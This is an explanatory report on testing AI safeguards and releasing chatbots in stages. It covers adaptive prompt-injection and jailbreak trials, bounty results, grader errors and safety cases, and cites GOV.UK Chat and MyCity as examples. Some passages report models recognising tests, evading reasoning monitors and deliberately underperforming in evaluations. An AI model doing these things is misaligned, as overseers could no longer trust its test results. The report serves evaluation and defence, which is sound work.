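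The 1% attack success rates given earlier for SecAlign++ and RAISED come from fixed attacks on the same benchmark. MetaSecAlign, one of the twelve defences, uses closely related training, and the success rate against it rose from 2% to 96% when the attacker adapted. RAISED may resist adaptive attacks better, but the 1% result is not evidence of that.

Nasr and colleagues did not test defences such as CaMeL, which fix their plan before reading any untrusted text, because the attacks would necessarily fail in most of the chosen scenarios.

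They also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On a subset of 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, the program succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively succeeded in all 29. That comparison favours the people, because many could try each scenario while the program had a single run of up to 800 attempts. Only three participants tried every scenario. The best of them succeeded in about 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. The participants' advantage therefore came largely from their number and variety, but many different people can also attack a public service.

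The competition also shows that a developer could truthfully report very different results depending on what they count. In one challenge, only 0.2% of the submissions against GPT-5 Mini succeeded, but at least one person beat each challenge in the competition.

A natural objection is that such attackers are unrealistic. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, told some of them how the defence worked, and let the ones targeting filters see the filters' scores. A fraudster sending a false invoice has none of these advantages.

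Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. Since the nineteenth century, security engineers have assumed that the attacker knows the design. The researchers accept that a defence can rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as ciphers do, but they don't think a defence is secure in that way if a cluster of ordinary chips can beat it in a day.

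A more practical reply is that successful attacks took few attempts in their data. When the search program succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed 13 attempts without a defence and 14 with spotlighting. The highest median for any combination of model and defence was 110, which a patient person could type in an afternoon. The objection is still partly right, because an operator wants to know how much harder a safeguard makes an attack, and a test that assumes almost unlimited resources can't measure that.

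### Eight questions and a handful of finds

Anthropic's trials of its classifiers come closer to measuring how much effort it takes to get past them. Cunningham and colleagues offered bounties to people who could use a single strategy to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

For grading, a model without safeguards first answered each question. A language model then turned those answers into a rubric, a list of the details that matter. Further model calls checked how many of those details an attacker's answer contained, and the answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the unprotected model's. An attack that passed on six or more of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

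The researchers divided the number of these finds by the number of attempts. They left out participants if the classifiers refused 5% or less of their queries, since those people may have been using the free access for something else.

| System | Finds | Attempts | Finds per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
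| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The intervals in the last column are not from the paper. They treat the finds as random events that occur at a steady rate, in which case the probability of exactly k finds is

P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

where λ is the average number one would expect if the trial ran many times. This is the Poisson distribution. The lower limit for 13 finds is the λ at which 13 or more would turn up only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the λ at which 13 or fewer would. These come to 6.9 and 22.2. For a single find, they are 0.03 and 5.6. Dividing by the attempts in thousands gives the intervals in the table.

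The final system's interval contains almost the whole of the first system's. Overlapping intervals can still hide a real difference, so a direct comparison is fairer. If the two systems were equally hard to beat, each of the 14 finds would have had a 695/893, or 77.8%, chance of falling in the first trial. The chance that the final system would see one or none is then

0.778^14 + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778^13 = 0.15

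Luck alone would produce a result this favourable about one time in seven, so these counts are not enough to show that the final system is the most robust of the four. Cunningham and colleagues describe it that way, and that is plausible.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow. The final trial took an estimated 1,736 hours, at about 114 attempts an hour, so many attempts must have been small variations on the one before. An attacker close to a solution is far more likely to succeed on the next attempt than one who has just started.

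The trials also differed from each other. The four systems guarded three different models. For the two later trials, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top bounty to $35,000, paid relatively more for attacks that worked on many questions, and gave participants sample questions with their rubrics. Most of these changes should have helped or encouraged the attackers, so the later systems may be better than they appear from their rates.

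The rule that half the detail is enough also matters because some jailbreaks make the model noticeably worse at its work. On a graduate-level science exam, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 49% and 32.3% under two of the attacks. The exam is multiple choice with four options, so 32.3% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. An attacker may therefore get a bad answer, though Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that do less damage.

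In the bounty trial of the two-stage cascade, participants made more than half a million attempts, but no single jailbreak got answers to all eight questions at a level of detail similar to the unprotected model's. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using substantial effort and automated tools. The trial's result therefore did not show what other attackers could do.

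### What a clean result rules out

A test without a single success doesn't show that the success rate is zero. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The output check that Deep and colleagues tested let through none of 15,000 attacks, so the upper limit on the success rate is 3/15,000, or 0.02%. On a service that receives a million such attacks a year, that would allow up to 200 successes. The limit also applies only to the kind of attacker tested, a program that kept revising its prompts, and not to a person who tries something the program would never generate.

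Small chances add up over many attempts, as the example of GAO's 300 prompts showed. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Combining the two rules shows how large a test has to be. To keep an attacker who makes m attempts below a 5% chance of success, p has to be below about 0.05/m. A clean test can show this only if 3/n is that small, so it needs

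n = 3 / (0.05/m) = 60 × m

attempts. Ruling out an attacker who will try 100 times therefore takes about 6,000 attempts without one success. A test to match GAO's 300 prompts would need 18,000. Real attackers learn from their failures, so these numbers are minimums.

This is a good reason for the benefits office to fix what it can in ordinary software. No realistic number of failed attack prompts would prove that a chatbot with access to every file will never reveal one. But if the lookup tool takes the claimant's number from the login, a programmer can read the code to verify that it retrieves only that claimant's file.

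### Measuring effort in hours

Testers can measure how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak instead of counting attempts. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. On the first, a tester needed 10 minutes to get answers to biological misuse requests, using a publicly known weakness. On the second, it took more than seven hours and a new attack. This roughly 40-fold increase came after several companies added extra safeguards.

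The institute has nevertheless found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. These jailbreaks get answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, so not every attack causes the loss of quality that Cunningham and colleagues measured.

The 40-fold figure applies to two models and one kind of misuse, which is among the best defended against. In another of the institute's comparisons, a jailbreak for biological requests took five hours to develop, while one for other harmful requests to the same model took 10 minutes. For an open-weight model, which anyone can download, a jailbreak took 20 minutes.

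More capable models aren't reliably harder to manipulate. When the institute compared models' scores on a science exam with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, the exam scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute concludes that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into them.

The hours needed to break a system are easier to interpret than percentages, because an operator can ask whether a particular attacker would spend that long. But an expert who has broken 20 systems will be faster than a novice, and automated tools can shorten the work for both. The institute expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours.

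The time also measures only how long the first discovery takes. Once somebody posts the method online, the next attacker may need 10 minutes, as with the first of the institute's two models. Seven hours of protection can therefore disappear overnight, and how long it stays lost depends on how fast the developer hears about the method and repairs the weakness.

### Fifteen models in one table

In May 2026, Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products, published a ranking that buyers might use to choose between models. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 harmful prompts, each sent on its own, and an average of about 466 attacks in which the attacker continued the conversation and adapted.

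Across the 15 models, the share of attacks that succeeded in longer conversations ranged from 8% to 88%. With single prompts the range was 2% to 65%, and the order was different:

| Model | Single prompts | Longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
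| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did badly with single prompts but had the lowest attack success rate of all in conversation. GPT-5.4 did almost as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts, but its rate in conversation was more than twice as high. Grok 4.1 Fast's rate was half as high with reasoning turned on, which lets a model work through a problem before it replies. An operator could turn reasoning off to save money without knowing that it affects safety.

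Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance. With about 466 attacks per model, a rate of 12% has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so the ranking among the models between 11% and 14% means very little. The results for particular subjects are even less reliable, since most combinations of model and subject had only five attacks. If none of the five succeeded, the true rate could still be as high as 45%. Conley and Chang warn against drawing conclusions from these small samples.

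Conley and Chang also tested the models without most of what an operator would add, including a system prompt and content filters, so a model with a poor score could still be part of a well-protected product. They chose prompts that were difficult and often successful, so the rates don't measure how common such attacks are in practice.

The overall success rate gives a rude answer the same weight as a dangerous one. Among the single prompts, hate speech, profanity and specialised advice had the highest success rates. Some developers may deliberately let their models swear or give specialised advice, in which case the ranking would partly reflect differences in rules rather than in the strength of the models' defences. A benefits office should care much more about the success rate for the type of content that would do the most harm in its own service than about the overall rate.

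The results in the table also go out of date quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since May, and a developer can change a model's safeguards without changing its name.

### When the grader is wrong

People can't read hundreds of thousands of replies, so most large tests rely on a program to decide which attacks succeeded. Its mistakes matter most when real successes are rare. If p is the true success rate, d the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes, the reported rate is

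p × d + (1 − p) × f

Take 10,000 attempts of which 10 truly succeed, so that p is 0.1%. A grader that recognises 90% of successes and is wrong about only 0.5% of failures would report

0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.005 = 0.0059

or 0.59%, nearly six times the true rate. This error is easy to correct, because people can read the 59 apparent successes and throw out the 50 false ones. The success that the grader missed is much harder to find, since it lies somewhere among 9,941 apparent failures. Testers can read a random sample of those, but a sample of 500 would have only about a 5% chance of including it.

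A grader is most likely to miss successful attacks when it resembles the safeguard. If both are language models trained on similar examples, the grader may miss the same replies the filter missed, and the test result will look clean. The output check in Deep and colleagues' study had the simplest form of this problem.

In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking program found a way to get high scores from its grader that were not evidence of a weakness in the defence. The researchers therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand. In their public competition, participants could appeal to human judges, who found errors in the automatic scoring.

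The scoring rule can also be too generous. When Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe and classifiers on a fixed set of jailbreaks, they counted an attack as stopped if the filter raised an alarm at any point in the reply. They note that their attack success rates may therefore be too low, since a reader might already have seen the useful part before the alarm.

### Models that recognise a test

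Test results can also be wrong if the model recognizes the test. A model that can tell a simulated mailbox from a real one may behave better in the simulation than in real use. This matters a lot when testers want to know whether an agent will obey planted instructions, break its operator's rules or hide what it has done, but less when they measure a separate filter, which scores text the same way whoever sent it.

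OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The two models scored about the same on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Similar scores are weaker evidence that the models behave similarly if the newer one recognises more of the tests.

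The share can be large. Forkast, a news site, reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found signs of test recognition in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model was set to reason at length. In the worst case, a model would never misbehave in a test it recognised. The reported failure rate would then be

reported rate = (1 − r) × real rate

where r is the share of tests it recognises. With r = 0.411, a reported rate of 1% would mean a real rate of 1.7%, which is a tolerable error. With r = 0.95 it would mean 20%. Testers also can't measure r well, because they mostly see it when the model mentions its suspicion in its written reasoning, and a model may suspect a test without writing so.

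A model's recognising that it is being tested doesn't alone show that it behaves differently as a result. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that models can deliberately do badly in an evaluation when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. At that time, it had no evidence of models doing this unprompted. These findings are a reason to be cautious about good results, but not to assume that they are fake.

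OpenAI draws a similar conclusion in a note it added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September. It wrote that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should consider this absence together with the findings on test recognition.

Testers can reduce the problem by making tests more like ordinary use. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tried to forecast misbehaviour by simulating deployment with traffic from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. A file that contains only a name, an income and a suspicious letter doesn't look like a real claimant's, so the benefits office could cheaply make its invented files more realistic by basing them on the letters it receives, including the spelling mistakes and the pages scanned upside down.

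### From results to an argument

An accurate test result doesn't by itself show that a service is safe enough to open to the public. Someone has to explain how the result relates to the harm that people fear. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power do this with a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

The AI Security Institute's principles for evaluating safeguards, published in February 2025, set out five steps for making such an argument about AI misuse. The developer first states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom. It then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, and plans how to reassess them after release. Finally, it explains why the evidence and the plan together are enough.

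In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues, some of them from the institute, worked through an example safety case for a hypothetical developer. The developer's red team estimates how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. A mathematical model then uses this estimate to calculate how many people would still get help and, from that, how much harm to expect.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the argument works. Imagine that 1,000 people a year want help with a weapon, and that they differ in persistence:

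| People | Give up after | Chance of finding a jailbreak by then | Number who get help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1 hour | 0% | 0 |
| 90 | 10 hours | 10% | 9 |
| 10 | 100 hours | 60% | 6 |

The safeguards reduce the number of people who get help each year from 1,000 to 15. If that help raises each person's chance of causing a disaster by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of extra disasters falls from 1 a year to 0.015, or about one every 67 years. The developer would still have to argue that this risk is acceptable given the service's benefits.

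This calculation assumes that attackers work alone. If one of them publishes a jailbreak that anyone can use, and the developer takes a month to repair it, about 83 people will get help in that month. That adds 0.083 expected disasters, over five times as many as a year of private discoveries. A repair within three days would reduce this to about 0.008. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the developer to keep updating its estimate after release and to respond quickly when it rises. In this example, faster repair would do more good than making the jailbreak somewhat harder to find.

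The weakness of such an argument is that red-teaming provides only one of its numbers, a rough estimate of the chance of finding a jailbreak. One expert's success after seven hours can't establish that 10% of amateurs would succeed within ten hours. The number of attackers is mostly guesswork, and assuming 100 very persistent people instead of 10 would raise the number who get help from 15 to 69. The effect of that help has to be estimated from experiments such as OpenAI's quizzes on anthrax and abrin, which had wide margins of error.

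Even an uncertain calculation is more useful than a success rate alone, because critics can see which number they disagree with and ask for better evidence. But it can also mislead the people who produce it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had treated it as paperwork because they assumed the plane was already safe.

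One protection against this is to write down before the test which result would refute the argument. The benefits office could decide not to open the chatbot if any tester retrieves even one detail from another claimant's invented file, however many attempts that takes. It should also let someone with no stake in the launch try to retrieve one.

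## Releasing in stages and deciding when to rely on the service

If nobody can retrieve such a detail, the benefits office can open its chatbot, but it doesn't have to admit every claimant on the same day. In a staged release, an operator opens a service to one group at a time, each larger or less trusted than the last, and decides between stages whether to continue. A mistake then affects fewer people before the operator can correct it.

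### Five stages for the benefits chatbot

The office could use a plan like the one below. The numbers are examples. The office should set its own before the first stage, because people tend to judge results generously when a launch date is near.

| Stage | What it can reveal | Go on if | Go back if | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use: 30 caseworkers, invented files | Wrong answers that an expert recognises, broken tools | Caseworkers accept 95% of answers, and no error would cost a claimant money | The chatbot shows a detail from the wrong file | Product manager |
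| Shadow deployment: real questions, but no claimant sees the replies | Unexpected wording, false refusals, delays, running costs | It refuses under 1% of legitimate questions and keeps up at the busiest hour | It gets a whole type of question wrong | Head of casework |
| Vetted outsiders: 200 volunteers, advice workers and paid attackers | What claimants misunderstand, attacks the office hadn't thought of | No serious weakness remains open | An attacker reaches another person's file, or an old weakness returns | Head of security |
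| A random 10% of claimants | Failures too rare for the smaller groups to meet | 30 days pass without a serious failure | One leak, or more complaints per question than the phone line gets | Director |
| Everyone | Attackers who waited, effects of scale | Each monthly review finds the service within its limits | The same limits as for the 10% | Director, though a duty officer can stop the service alone |

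Going back means returning to whichever earlier stage can test the repair. The product manager can decide about internal use because only staff are exposed to the errors. After that, the decision should belong to someone who is accountable for any harm and whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch date. Stopping the service should also be easier than starting it. A duty officer who sees a leak overnight should be able to close the chatbot without a meeting, but only the director should be able to reopen it.

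*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access to a model, because auditors may soften their findings if the developer can take away their access. The benefits office could similarly let the domestic abuse charity choose some of its vetted outsiders. For the next stage, it should draw claimants at random, since volunteers are probably more comfortable with chatbots than the people who normally phone.

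### A month in the shadows

The 0.05% refusal rate given earlier for Anthropic's probe and classifier comes from a shadow deployment, in which Cunningham and colleagues ran the filter on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 without letting it block anybody.

A refusal rate this low is hard to measure without real traffic, because a filter that refuses 0.05% of exchanges would refuse only two or three in a sample of 5,000. To estimate the rate to within a tenth of its value at 95% confidence, a developer needs about (1.96 / 0.1)² = 384 refusals, which takes roughly 770,000 exchanges. The developer can also use real traffic to measure how often the probe triggers the larger classifier, and so estimate what the filter will cost to run.

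The trial refused nobody, so it could not show how people react to refusals. A legitimate user might have rephrased the question or given up. An attacker would have learned something from each refusal, so a shadow deployment cannot show how long a filter would hold up against someone who adapts. It also doesn't identify the harmful requests a filter misses, and a filter that flagged nothing would have a perfect refusal rate of zero. Anthropic needed the separate bounty trials to measure resistance to attack.

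A chatbot is harder than a filter to test in shadow mode, where the system runs on real cases but its output isn't used. The benefits office can give the chatbot questions that claimants send by web form and compare its drafts with the caseworkers' replies. But this doesn't test follow-up questions, because those depend on the chatbot's first answer, which claimants never see. The office also has to disconnect any tool that takes actions, so that the trial doesn't send real letters. If the office rents its model from another company, it needs a lawful basis for sharing claimants' questions with that company, even though it discards the replies.

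### How long a small stage has to last

Suppose a service will handle a million conversations a day, and one in 100,000 ends in a serious failure. If the operator exposes 1% of the traffic, that is 10,000 conversations a day and 0.1 failures a day, or one every ten days on average. The chance of at least one failure within d days is

1 − e^(−0.1 × d)

This is 63% after ten days and reaches 95% after about 30, because e^(−3) is 0.05. Other shares give other waits:

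| Share exposed | Average wait for the first failure | Wait for a 95% chance of one | Further failures during a two-day repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 days | 300 days | 0.02 |
| 1% | 10 days | 30 days | 0.2 |
| 10% | 1 day | 3 days | 2 |
| 100% | 2.4 hours | 7.2 hours | 20 |

Someone has to suffer the first failure, whatever share of users the operator exposes. A small stage limits the harm afterwards, while the operator investigates and repairs the fault. Over the two days this takes, a full release would harm 20 more people, but a 1% release would probably harm no one else.

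These waits assume that somebody recognises the failure. If monitoring catches only half of failures, the waits double. A claimant who believes a wrong answer won't complain, and may find out only when a payment stops months later.

A small operator can't wait for failures this rare to appear. If the benefits office has 2,000 conversations a day, a 1% stage would contain 20, and a one-in-100,000 failure would take an average of 5,000 days to appear. This is why the plan above uses 10%, which gives 200 conversations a day, or 6,000 in 30 days. If none fails, the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on the failure rate at one in 2,000. At full release, that could still mean one failure a day. This might be tolerable for a muddled answer about gifts, but not for giving a claimant's address to a violent former partner. The office has to make that disclosure impossible in the lookup software before any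 claimant uses the chatbot.

This arithmetic fails for attackers because they don't turn up at random. If 50 of a service's users are determined to abuse it, a random 1% of users would include none of them 61% of the time (0.99^50). An attacker who is included has a good reason to wait, since the operator will probably fix a jailbreak used during the trial, while one saved for full release can be used on everybody. The operator would therefore see a quiet month whether the service was strong or attackers were waiting. On the day of full release, failures could go from none to thousands once somebody posts the method.

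Someone who finds a weakness during a limited release may save it until the full release. Paying testers to attack the service partly solves this problem, because they earn more by reporting a weakness at once than by saving it. The operator can also keep tight limits on new accounts for the first weeks after full release, when anyone who has saved a weakness is likely to use it.

### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

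OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use to produce misleading text in bulk. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes how the company published four sizes of the model between February and November, starting with the smallest. Between releases, the company studied the risks with outside partners. It found little misuse, although it couldn't see what people did with the model on their own computers.

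Each stage released a more powerful model rather than adding users, since anybody could download every version. OpenAI could delay the next release but couldn't undo an earlier one, because nobody can recall a downloaded model. It also couldn't control what others released. Other researchers reproduced GPT-2 during those months, and larger models were already public by the time of OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*. The company still finished the plan, to give others a test case. Leaks can also cut a staged release short. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, reports that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first offered access through its own servers.

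A developer that keeps the model on its own servers has more control. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company wanted defenders to fix such flaws before models with similar skills became common. It would consider a general release once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try the safeguards first on a less capable model.

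Testing the safeguards elsewhere made sense, because a bank looking for bugs in its own software has little reason to jailbreak the model. Use by vetted users can show what a model is able to do, but it is poor evidence of how well the safeguards will hold up against unvetted users.

Anthropic reported that by 22 May about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that repair had become the bottleneck. The company had told open-source maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Most of the rest were still within the usual 90-day window, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. A laboratory test of the model could hardly have revealed this bottleneck, because it came from having too few people to fix the flaws.

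Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries, would get access once they met the company's security requirements. It also said that Anthropic had not yet developed safeguards good enough for a general release. One week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says that Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the new version for vetted partners, and that Fable 5's safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release".

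Anthropic had some evidence for this. An outside bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. The safeguards may also have been nearly finished on 2 June. But Anthropic set the condition for wider access and decided for itself that it had met that condition, so outsiders had no threshold to check the decision against. By November the staged release had become two permanent levels of access. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations and Fable 5.2, the same model with more safeguards, to everybody else.

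### Going back

Fable 5 had been public for three days when, on 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past some of Fable 5's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same minor flaws, and that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't be grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after what Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls a "fragile truce".

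Whoever was right, a service that ran only on Fable 5 was down for twelve working days. Operators usually plan to roll back after their own mistakes, but a developer or a government can also force them to do so.

A rollback restores the last version of the service that worked. The operator has to save the model version, system prompt, filters, source documents and tool permissions together, because a prompt written for one model may work badly with another. It should also practise rollbacks, so that it knows whether one takes five minutes or two days. A rollback can't undo all the damage. The chatbot may already have sent a letter, and any instructions that an attacker planted in its stored notes will still be there, so the operator also has to clear any notes written since the fault began.

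Turning off one feature is often enough. A feature switch is a setting in ordinary software that disables a single function. If hidden instructions in letters are fooling the benefits chatbot, the office can use a switch to stop it reading letters while still letting claimants ask about the rules.

The office also needs a fallback that doesn't use AI, such as a phone line or a paper form, and enough staff to run it. Suppose the chatbot handles 2,000 conversations a day, half of its users would phone if it closed, and staff can answer 500 calls a day. Then 500 calls a day would go unanswered, or 6,000 over an absence as long as Fable 5's. An office that cuts its phone team to pay for the chatbot loses this fallback. A second model is a useful addition to the non-AI fallback. The order did not affect Anthropic's older models, so an operator could have switched to one that Friday evening if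 it had already tested its prompts and filters on that model.

### GOV.UK Chat and MyCity

Two government chatbots show the difference a gradual release can make, though they also differ in other ways. Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS) built GOV.UK Chat to answer questions using the guidance on the government's website. New York City built the MyCity chatbot to tell business owners about the city's rules.

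Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes three internal phases, which included attacks by colleagues from across government, followed by a trial with a dozen users and another with 1,000. Then came two pilots and an unannounced opening:

| Stage of GOV.UK Chat | Users | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Web pilot, first on selected business pages | 10,136 | 23,838 |
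| App pilot, four weeks | 641 | 2,670 |
| Open to all users of the government's app but not announced, 26 March to 14 May 2026 | over 7,800 | over 15,000 |

In a variation on staged release, GDS opened the chatbot to every app user without telling them. This kept demand low, so GDS could watch the service in real conditions and still have time to react. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service, 2026) announced the launch on 14 May. The app had 563,000 registered users at the time, who could choose whether to turn the chatbot on, according to *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026).

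The Government Digital Service (GDS)'s *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, and that the safeguards stopped all 508 jailbreak attempts during the two pilots. By the 3/n rule, that result is compatible with a jailbreak success rate of up to 0.6%, and few of those attempts can have come from experts. A failure that affects one question in 100,000 had only a 23% chance of appearing in the pilots' 26,508 questions. GDS had already conceded in *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) that it couldn't rule out every inappropriate response. It had AISI and others attack the system before release, and it monitors the live service.

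New York City released its MyCity chatbot to the public in September 2023. In early 2024, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY found that it was telling businesses to break the law. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the chatbot said employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. The city kept it online, added disclaimers and improved some answers. In March 2025, the city extended the chatbot to city services in general.

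The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot still gave different answers to identical questions. The city's technology office claimed over 95% accuracy, but the auditors said it had divided by the wrong total and that the rates for August 2025 should have been between 84.8% and 92.7%. The auditors also reported that 71% of user feedback was negative, while the office put the figure at about 2.25%. Both percentages seem to come from roughly the same 50 complaints. The auditors divided them by the 70 people who left a rating, while the office divided them by all the questions, which counts everyone who left no rating as satisfied. Neither figure is a good estimate of how many users were unhappy, because people who leave ratings aren't typical.

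The accuracy rates of the two chatbots overlap, so a government can't decide whether to open a service from an accuracy rate alone. GDS counts an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published guidance, and many of the answers that fail are incomplete. Leaving out one childcare scheme is much less harmful than telling an employer to take workers' tips.

GOV.UK Chat opened two and a half years after MyCity's chatbot, and GDS credits better models with part of its improvement. Its figures also come from its operator, whereas auditors examined MyCity's. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that releasing in stages made GOV.UK Chat accurate, but it does show that GDS used each stage to decide about the next. New York had no such decision to make. City officials told the auditors that they had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta, a label for products still on trial. The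 chatbot was gone by 4 February 2026, because a new mayor looking for savings called it "functionally unusable".

### What the public teaches, and what it risks

The best argument for releasing a service to the public gradually is that people will ask things testers wouldn't. In the web pilot, people phrased questions in ways that GOV.UK Chat couldn't answer with confidence, so GDS had it ask them to clarify. It now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. New York's auditors got a detailed answer when they asked about summer camps for a "5 year old kid", but no useful answer for a "kid 5 year old". Testers who write careful English would probably miss this problem, which people still learning the language would often encounter.

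The objection to learning this way is that the public bears the risk. In NYU Tandon's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*, Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the city's decision to keep the chatbot running "reckless and irresponsible". A disclaimer doesn't answer this objection, because the waiter who loses tips and the tenant who loses a flat may never have used the chatbot, so they can't have agreed to take part in its trial.

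Stoyanovich's objection is decisive against MyCity, where the city learned of the errors in early 2024 but auditors were still finding unreliable answers in late 2025. It is weaker against a trial that exposes people to small mistakes and then corrects them. Before opening its chatbot, the benefits office could promise that no claimant will have to repay money received because of a wrong answer. The office would then bear more of the cost of the chatbot's errors and have a reason to find and fix them quickly.

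### Deciding to depend on it

The office should compare the chatbot with what claimants have now. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, the chatbot answers all of them and gets 100 wrong. The phone line gets 30 wrong, but 400 callers give up before anybody answers. If a wrong answer does w units of harm and no answer does u, the chatbot is better when

100 × w < 30 × w + 400 × u, which is the same as w < 5.7 × u

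A wrong answer about opening hours isn't much worse than no answer, but a wrong answer about the deadline to appeal against an eviction could be far more than six times as bad as none, because the claimant stops looking for the right date. The office can therefore rely on the chatbot for some questions and send others straight to a person.

Telling users to check the answers helps less than it seems to, since most people ask a benefits office because they can't judge the answer themselves. GAO noted in 2024 that developers say their models aren't fully reliable and that users should apply their own judgement, but a link to the exact paragraph of guidance is more useful than a warning. GOV.UK Chat links to its sources.

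The decision to rely on the service also has to be revisited when the model changes. GDS built its system so that it can move to new models, and each change puts earlier test results in doubt. Overall accuracy can hide new errors. Suppose a new model corrects 50 of the 100 wrong answers in a set of 1,000 questions but gets 40 others wrong that the old model got right. Accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, but someone still has to read those 40 answers before the change goes ahead.

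The office should repeat its post-repair tests on any new model, and also check that the model still follows the system prompt, uses the tools correctly, handles misspellings and answers fast enough. GDS found that recent models were more powerful but slower, and its answers took an average of 10.7 seconds. After these tests, the new model should go through a shadow deployment and a small public stage, as the original did. The office should run a shorter version of the same checks when it adds new source documents, because New York's auditors thought that continual updates to the chatbot's data might be one reason its answers varied.

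### What the law requires, and of whom

Three American states have laws on the most advanced models, but these laws apply to developers and leave nearly all the decisions above to the operator.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the National Law Review, it covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The threshold is based on the computing used in training, so even a very capable model can fall outside the definition if it was trained with less.

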